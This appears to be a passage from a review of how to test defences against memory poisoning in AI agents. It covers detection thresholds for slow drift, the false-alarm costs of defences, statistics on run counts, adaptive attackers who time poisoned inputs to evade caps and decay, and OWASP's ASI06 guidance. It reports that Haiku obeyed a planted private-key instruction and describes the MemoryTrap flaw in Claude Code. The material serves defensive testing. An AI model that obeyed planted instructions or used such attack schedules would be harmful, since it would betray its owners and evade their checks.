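A monitor may detect a slow attack too late. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied this with four simulated robots. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings and increased it at a constant rate. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and a detector raised an alarm when the prediction errors became unusual. Each condition had 80 episodes.

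The detectors missed very slow drift but caught faster drift, with a sharp threshold between the two. The threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings, but hardly at all on the size of the predicting network.

For a one-legged robot called Hopper, some rates of drift were also fast enough to do harm but too slow to trigger an alarm in time. At one setting, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector fired. The detectors needed about 50 steps of altered readings. Hopper is unstable, and even with almost no drift it fell in about half of all episodes, so the false readings did not cause every fall.

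Hong also tested an offset that swung back and forth, and no detector flagged it at any strength tested. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative errors cancelling out, but the offset's small size may also be part of the reason. By the end of a full episode, the steadily growing offset was 700 times as large as the peak of the swinging one at the same setting.

Little of this carries over directly to an agent's memory. The robots did not learn during the test, so the false readings never built up in a stored state, and the numerical thresholds don't apply to text. The point about timing does carry over, because any alarm that waits for several pieces of evidence can come too late. With no defence, the purchasing agent stops its checks on day 5. If its owner reviews a monthly report, the supplier has weeks to send a false invoice. A test should therefore record when the first harmful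 action and the first alarm occur, not just whether there is an alarm.

### What defences cost in ordinary use

Nearly all of an agent's inputs are harmless, so a defence with even a small error rate can mishandle many of them. In AgentDojo, false alarms from one detector of planted instructions reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites that result and measures how four memory defences affect an agent when there is no attack. The agent read the first 150 turns of each of five long conversations and then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran every condition three times.

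| Defence | Blocked or withheld | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Search each turn for suspicious phrases | nothing | 0% |
| Block turns that don't come from the user | nothing | 0% |
| Ask a model whether each turn is suspicious | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Ask a model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 2.2% of retrieved memories | 3.0% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The source check could not have made a mistake, because the conversations didn't record where each turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. It could reduce accuracy much more in an agent that learns from emails and documents.

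The check on retrieved memories did more damage than the accuracy figures show. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only two gave any reason for distrust. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a correct answer wrong in only three cases. Such losses might do more harm when an agent acts on its memories, for instance if the missing memory is a rule about new bank accounts. In this test, the checking model saw neither the question nor the original turn. Bhowmik suggests showing it both, but did not try this.

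A fair test of a defence compares agents that differ only in the defence. An earlier version of the study wrongly reported that the defence, a check on retrieved memories, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The agent with the defence had used a different model from the agent without it, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### How many runs are enough?

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so one run per condition is weak evidence, and even ten may not be enough. In Gadgil and colleagues' single-session test, Haiku obeyed the private-key instruction in eight of ten runs, but with the same instruction and task in the first session of the longer sequence, it obeyed in six of ten.

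If an attack succeeds in six of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 31% to 83%. With the same proportion in 80 runs, the number Hong used, the interval narrows to between 49% and 70%. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the team can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/n. For ten runs, the limit is 26% (the approximation is rough for so few runs), and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs. To reliably tell a 10% success rate from a 20% one, a team needs about 200 runs of each version.

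These numbers assume independent runs, but 20 probe tasks run on the same memory are not independent, because they all depend on what that memory contains. In Bhowmik's results, the two defences that never blocked anything should have had no effect, yet in one conversation accuracy was 6.1 points higher with one of them and 9.1 points higher with the other than with no defence. The agent had built a separate memory each time, and the memories differed.

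A team that compares one attacked memory with one honest memory could easily mistake normal variation for the effect of an attack. Building 20 pairs of memories and running ten probes on each pair is better than running 200 probes on one pair. The honest copies also show how much variation is normal, which the team needs to know before it can say that an attacked copy has recovered.

Testing with pairs of attacked and honest histories gets expensive when the histories are long. Four attack patterns against four versions of an agent, with 20 pairs each, require 320 attacked histories and as many honest ones. A team can save money by trying every combination a few times and then using most of its runs on the attacks that came closest to succeeding. It should use fresh runs for the final figures, because the most successful attack in a small trial probably did well partly by luck.

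### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can pass a test simply because the test's attacker was naive. In a 2025 study cited by Gadgil and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, and bypassed them with success rates above 90%. The preference system CAPTURE let through more than twice as many attacks when the attacker could practise against its published weights.

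For a slow attack, knowing the defence mostly means knowing when to write. Suppose the purchasing agent uses both the cap and decay, no complaints arrive, and the attacker can afford 100 reviews:

- An attacker who knows nothing about the defence posts all 100 on the first day. The cap discards 90 of them, and the checks are back the next day.
- One who posts two a day keeps the checks off from day 7 to day 50, or 44 days.
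- One who knows both rules posts ten on the first day and then one a day to replace what decay removes. The checks stay off for 91 days.

The tester should therefore give the simulated attacker the cap, the decay rate and any alarm thresholds, along with a copy of the agent to practise on. If the memory is a simple score, the tester can calculate the best attack schedule exactly. If the memory is text, the attacker has to search by trying different wordings and timings on the copy and keeping what works. A failed search doesn't prove the agent is safe, because a better attacker might succeed, so the tester should report how many attempts the attacker had.

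### What OWASP asks for

The most prominent security checklist for AI agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Released in December 2025, it lists ten major risks and was drawn up with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning.

*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, explains the entry's purpose and argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials and code execution paths. Its main example is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. After a developer copied a project and approved the installation of the packages it needed, malicious content reached the agent's persistent memory and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically. From there it could affect other projects, even after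 a restart. Anthropic fixed that route by removing user memories from the system prompt. The malicious content in this case was planted all at once, but *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security company PointGuard AI, also lists gradual drift caused by "repeated small taints" among the patterns the entry covers.

*Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, by the software developer Velida, quotes the entry's nine guidelines and applies them to a personal health assistant. Several match remedies discussed earlier, such as recording sources, letting unverified memories expire and keeping snapshots for rollback. Others involve looking for suspicious updates or update frequencies and stopping an agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory. High-impact memories should need two separate signs of trust, such as a good provenance score and a person's approval.

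The guidelines also ask for adversarial tests, but Gadgil and colleagues note that OWASP's framework provides no method for measuring how an attack persists across sessions. A developer could therefore follow the guidelines with a test that misses slow attacks. Velida proposes a test that loads a conversation that already contains poisoned messages and checks whether the assistant's next answer still follows its instructions. Velida also suggests an alert for any conversation with more than 100 messages, but an attacker who adds one message to each of 100 conversations would not trigger it.
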